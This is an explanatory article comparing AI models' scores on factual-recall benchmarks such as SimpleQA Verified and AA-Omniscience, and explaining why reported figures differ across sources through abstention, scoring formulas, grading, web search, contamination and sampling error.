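In December, Google released Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model. It scored 68.7%, according to Slashdot's *Google Releases Gemini 3 Flash, Promising Improved Intelligence and Efficiency* (2025), compared with 28.1% for the previous Flash model. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) reported results for six small or low-cost models. The table combines Google's SimpleQA Verified scores from these three releases. Google labels the test "parametric knowledge", which implies that the models answered without search.

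| Model | Score (%) | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1 | November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.7 | December 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.3 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.9 | November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3 | November 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.1 | March 2026 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.5 | March 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5 | March 2026 |
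| GPT-5 mini | 9.5 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5 | March 2026 |

The smaller Gemini models improved more than the Pro model. Gemini 3 Flash scored 14 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored almost four times as high as the previous Flash-Lite model. These gains complicate OpenAI's explanation that recall comes from scale but don't refute it, because Google hasn't published the models' sizes and the newer ones may be larger. Better training data or contamination could also have raised the scores.

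Google itself ran every model in the March table on SimpleQA Verified. Its methods document, *Model Evaluation* (2026), notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently declined to answer and replied that it didn't have "reliable information" on the topic. The model's 5.5% score therefore reflects mostly abstentions rather than wrong answers. Google didn't publish the abstention rates, so readers can't tell from the table whether Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored higher, also made more errors than Haiku.

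Neither document says whether the March scores are accuracy or F-scores. The distinction hardly matters for a model that answers every question, but in September GPT-5 mini had an accuracy of 17.3% and an F-score of 24.6%. Its March score of 9.5% is well below both, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Google tested it at its highest reasoning setting in March and at the standard setting in September, and the higher setting may have made it decline to answer more often.

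The March results also show that good recall doesn't guarantee accuracy on other factual tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 15 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA Verified but about 10 points lower on Google's FACTS Benchmark Suite (40.6% versus 50.4%). FACTS tests recall, but also whether a model sticks to a document it is given, uses search well and describes images correctly.

Google has left SimpleQA out of several of its main results tables since Gemini 3. The tables in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) don't include it. Google DeepMind's results for its newest models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, also omit SimpleQA. They cover 17 tests, many of them on coding, computer use and cybersecurity.

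The omitted scores weren't necessarily bad. In independent tests, Epoch AI measured 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But it also measured 67% for Gemini 3 Flash, so a SimpleQA row would have shown no improvement between the two Flash models.

On another factuality test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. If the overall score is still the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as in the first version, Claude Fable 5.1 would have got about 22% wrong and abstained on about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon, which was no more accurate, would have got at most about 14% wrong and abstained on at least 18%. The questions are different from SimpleQA's, but the higher abstention rate looks like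 a real change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which declined only 1% of the questions in Google's 2025 test.

### How Anthropic measures Claude

Anthropic puts more weight on wrong answers than Google does. It tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, on three factual tests without web search: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience, and Anthropic's own set of difficult questions, 100Q-Hard. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card, the main measure was the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. This is the penalty score that Wei and colleagues proposed, with *p* set to 1.

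Claude's ranking depends heavily on the measure used. In Google's September 2025 comparison, Claude Opus 4 came ninth of 13 models by accuracy and seventh by F-score. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have come fourth, with 2.9 points per hundred questions, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (11.7), GPT-5 (7.2) and o3 (3.9). The other nine models would have scored below zero.

On 100Q-Hard, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and expressed uncertainty on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong and a net score (correct minus wrong) of 33.1. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 39.2%. Mythos Preview's result is about half again as high as Opus 4.6's, though the summary describes it as nearly double. Anthropic wrote these questions itself, so the percentages aren't comparable with SimpleQA scores.

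Anthropic also counted correct, incorrect and abstaining answers on four factual tests for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. The 92% figure in *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) appears to come from a different test, MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its usual answer when a prompt pressures it to. A model that gives the same wrong date with and without pressure can still pass MASK, so a 92% honesty rate doesn't imply an 8% hallucination rate on SimpleQA.

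The available SimpleQA Verified scores suggest that newer Claude models recall more than the Claude 4 models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 29.3%, well above both the accuracy and the F-score that Google found for Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI measured 46% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. Some of the rise could come from the newer models answering more often, and a single score for each model doesn't separate this from better recall.

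### Grok, DeepSeek and scores with web search

Grok's scores don't form a clear trend, because they come from different versions of the test and different kinds of model. Grok 3 Beta scored 43.6% on the original SimpleQA in May 2025. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of xAI's cheaper models, scored 19.5% on SimpleQA Verified. Epoch AI measured 48% on SimpleQA Verified for a model xAI released in July 2026, well below the 74% it found for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released five months earlier.

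DeepSeek's R1 scored 30.1% on the original test in Google DeepMind's May 2025 table. On SimpleQA Verified, the version DeepSeek released later that month had 32.7% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 63.7%, almost four times that of Claude Opus 4. Like most models in Google's comparison, this version of R1 rarely declined to answer.

Scores obtained with web search belong in a separate list, because search makes SimpleQA much easier. Haas and colleagues report "near perfect performance" with tools but do not give each model's score. High scores are expected because the questions were written from web pages, so a model that remembers very little can score above 90% by finding the right page. R1 with search could therefore outscore Gemini 3 Pro without it, even though Gemini 3 Pro recalls far more.

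## Why sources give different scores for the same model

OpenAI has published more than one SimpleQA score for several of its models. GPT-4o's published accuracy was 38.2% in November 2024 and 44% in August 2025. Between April and August 2025, o3's score rose from 49% to 54% and o4-mini's from 20% to 24%. OpenAI lists o1's accuracy as 42.6% in *simple-evals* but 47% in the o3 system card. All these scores are from the original test, without web search.

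OpenAI says in its GPT-5 system card that the comparison figures for live models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ slightly from the figures at launch. The o3 system card, released in April, includes the same note.

GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini all scored four to six points higher in the August table. A single change in how OpenAI ran the test would raise all three scores, while it would be a coincidence if all three models had improved by that much. OpenAI did update GPT-4o repeatedly, but the three dated versions in *simple-evals*, from May to November 2024, are within 1.3 points of each other, so those updates barely affected recall.

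Google's tests a month later suggest a change in the test. The table compares F-scores on the original SimpleQA without search. OpenAI's scores are calculated from its accuracy and hallucination rates, and Google's from the differences that Haas and colleagues reported between the two question sets.

| Model | OpenAI, first figure | OpenAI, August 2025 | Google, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
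| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 44.9 | 38.4 |
| o3 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| o4-mini | 20.1 | 24.1 | 20.5 |
| gpt-5-thinking | | 56.4 | 50.5 |

Google's scores are within a point of OpenAI's first figures and about four to six points below OpenAI's August figures. Google tested the versions available to developers, so those versions apparently hadn't improved. OpenAI may have tested different versions in August, or it may have changed its prompt, grader or answer key. A cleaner answer key and more lenient grading could explain the increase, because similar corrections by Google raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 4.4 points. More guessing wasn't the cause, since o3 answered nearly every question both times and GPT-4o abstained more often in August.

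The gap for o1 is harder to explain. OpenAI was already reporting 47% in February 2025, and *simple-evals* doesn't give a version date for o1, so there is no way to check whether the two figures are for the same version. GPT-4.5's score is 62.5% in both its launch post and *simple-evals*.

### Telling the model to guess

OpenAI warns in its notes to *simple-evals* that test results are sensitive to the prompt and that published prompts vary a lot. On SimpleQA, the prompt matters most for models that often decline to answer.

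Epoch AI originally gave each model only the question. On the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Epoch reports the percentage of all questions answered correctly, so Haiku could not have scored above 18% even if every answer it gave was correct.

On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began adding a short instruction after every question, on the advice of a group called Generality Labs. Epoch now starts the instruction with "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for the model's single best guess. It chose the wording after testing nine candidate instructions, as well as no instruction, on all 1,000 questions with 12 models. The models that Epoch retested had declined to answer an average of 15% of questions before the change, and declined under 1% after it. Epoch then retired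 its old scores, which aren't comparable with the new ones.

The table shows accuracy scores on SimpleQA Verified that Epoch AI listed in November 2026, including those in its *Gemini 3 Flash* and *Qwen3-Max*. Epoch generally follows Google's method, which excludes search. Two of the models also appeared in Google's results.

| Model | Epoch AI (%) | Google (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | |
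| Gemini 3 Flash | 67 | 68.7 (December 2025) |
| Qwen3-Max | 49 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 5.5 (March 2026) |

The highest score any model has reached in Epoch's tests is 94%.

Epoch's independent score for Google's Gemini 3 Flash is close to Google's own, but its score for Claude Haiku 4.5 is more than twice the one Google reported. Epoch's instruction to guess probably accounts for most of that difference, because Google had noted that Haiku consistently declined to answer.

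The instruction makes Epoch's scores fairer for comparing how much models know, but useless for judging how often a model hallucinates. Without the instruction, Haiku attempted only 18% of the questions, so it answered at most 18% wrongly. With the instruction, if it abstains as rarely as the average model, it answers about 86% wrongly. Someone choosing a chatbot would probably care more about how it behaves without the instruction.

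### Accuracy or F-score

Google reports an F-score, while Epoch reports accuracy. The F-score is higher than accuracy for models that decline some questions. If *A* is a model's accuracy and *r* is the share of questions it attempts, its F-score is 2A / (1 + r). This equals the accuracy if the model attempts every question and is almost twice the accuracy if it declines nearly all of them. In Google's September 2025 test, the F-score was 0.3 points higher than accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.1 points higher for Claude Opus 4.

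Google's November 2025 figure of 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be accuracy or an F-score, but is more likely an F-score based on the formula. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the questions in Google's test, as it did in Epoch's, though the rate may have differed under Google's settings. If 29.3% was its accuracy, it was right on 81% of the questions it attempted, while no model in Google's September comparison got above 56%. If 29.3% was its F-score, it was right on about 20% of all questions and about 55% of those it attempted, close to Claude Opus 4's 54.1%.

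### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

Discrepancies are larger for "hallucination rate" because sources define it differently. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis leave correct answers out of the denominator. The same method would raise GPT-4o's 2024 SimpleQA rate from 60.8% to 98.4%.

The two definitions can also rank models in opposite orders. In Google's September 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 73.8% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 43.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Pro has the higher rate under the AA-Omniscience definition, at 97.5% compared with 82.2% for Flash-Lite. Pro answered far more questions correctly, but it almost never abstained on the rest.

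The AA-Omniscience rate is useful for checking whether a model declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. It is a poor guide to how many errors a user will see, because it leaves out the questions the model gets right. On the original version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that can answer very few questions correctly can still achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question.

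A model's hallucination rate on one test doesn't carry over to another, even when both rates are calculated with the same formula. The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on AA-Omniscience was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, so it can't have been above 62%. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2% of Epoch's bare questions. Its accuracy was about 74%, so it would have answered about 24% wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 92% under the AA-Omniscience definition. The two tests use different questions, and differences in the instructions may also have affected how often the model abstained.

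AA-Omniscience has since changed too. GPT-6 Astra led the original version with an overall score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, while Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 1.1 with 54. Artificial Analysis says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

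### Graders and question sets

Two testers can also grade the same response differently. The answer key for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578, and one model answered 2,111,532. OpenAI's grading prompt led the grader to mark this answer wrong, but it is well within the range Google accepts. Google accepted a range of answers on 96 of the 201 numeric questions it classified, which is less than a tenth of the test. Using these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 1.9 points.

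Other grading differences change the hallucination rate but not accuracy. One question asks how many years Burt worked in the Optics and Design department in the television series *Severance*, and the accepted answer is seven. A model replied that the show doesn't give an exact number. A grader could count this as an abstention or as a false claim about the show, and Haas and colleagues found that the old grader graded such responses inconsistently. They added examples to the grader's prompt so that it would count these responses as abstentions.

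The average F-score of the 13 models that Google tested on both question sets was only 0.3 points lower on SimpleQA Verified, but individual models' scores can shift enough to reverse a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 was 2.6 points ahead of o4-mini on the original and 4.7 points behind it on SimpleQA Verified, with the same grader both times. A difference of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better when a source gives one model's score on the original test and the other's on SimpleQA Verified.

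### Web search and contamination

Web search makes a much bigger difference than any of these choices, and rankings don't always separate scores with search from scores without it. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, ranks 44 models on SimpleQA using only self-reported scores. The average is 37.8%, but the leader, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, has 97.1%, which is about the highest score possible given the test's faulty questions. DeepSeek's R1 had an accuracy of 32.7% on SimpleQA Verified without tools, so the 97.1% almost certainly comes from a test with search.

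A model with search may also find the test itself online. Both question sets and their answers are public, so the model could copy the accepted answer instead of looking up the fact in an ordinary source.

Contamination, where a model memorises the test's questions and answers during training, can produce a similar result without search. Learning the same facts from Wikipedia doesn't count as contamination, because SimpleQA is meant to test what a model remembers from ordinary sources. Readers can't tell the two apart from a high score alone.

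Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified, and the model's results on other tests give some grounds for this. In Epoch AI's tests, Qwen3-Max and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (73% and 71%), but Qwen3-Max scored 49% on SimpleQA Verified and Haiku scored 13%. Qwen3-Max also scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified, although it was 13 points behind on GPQA Diamond.

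An unusually high SimpleQA score alongside a modest GPQA score doesn't prove contamination. GPT-4.5 also had this pattern, and OpenAI attributed its knowledge to larger-scale training. A better check would be to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the model's score fell more than other models' scores.

Test makers can make contamination less likely by keeping questions and answers away from programs that collect training data. Epoch blocks bots from the pages where it shows each question with the models' answers, but the questions had already been published. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it removed the 600 questions it had made public.

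### Sampling error

Some differences between models are too small to be meaningful. SimpleQA's questions are a sample of the short factual questions its writers could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy *p* on *N* questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N). When accuracy is near 50%, the margin is about ±1.5 percentage points on the original 4,326 questions and ±3.1 points on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified.

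This kind of error can't explain why OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o rose from 38% to 44%, unless OpenAI changed the questions. If the same model answers the same questions twice, its score can change only through random variation in its answers and the grading, most of which cancels out over thousands of questions.

The difference between two models' scores has a larger margin of error than a single score, because both scores are uncertain. The table gives approximate margins for several comparisons, treating the two scores as independent. The true margins are usually somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. All scores are without search, and differences and margins are in percentage points.

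| Comparison | Test and source | Difference | Margin | Exceeds margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, accuracy | Original, OpenAI | +24.3 | 2.0 | Yes |
| o1 to o3, accuracy | Original, OpenAI | +2 | 2.1 | No |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking, accuracy | Original, OpenAI | +1 | 2.1 | No |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking, hallucination rate | Original, OpenAI | −6 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | Verified, Google | +17.6 | 4.2 | Yes |
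| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Verified, Epoch AI | +7 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | Verified, Epoch AI | +1 | 4.4 | No |

OpenAI called the drop in hallucination rate from o3 to gpt-5-thinking slight, but at six points it is well beyond sampling error. Accuracy rose by one point, which could be sampling error.

SimpleQA Verified, Google's shorter version of the test, has a larger margin of error, so small differences between models are less conclusive. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on it was 4.4 points higher than GPT-5's, almost exactly the margin of error. On the original questions, Gemini's F-score was 4.6 points higher, about twice the margin for a test of that size.
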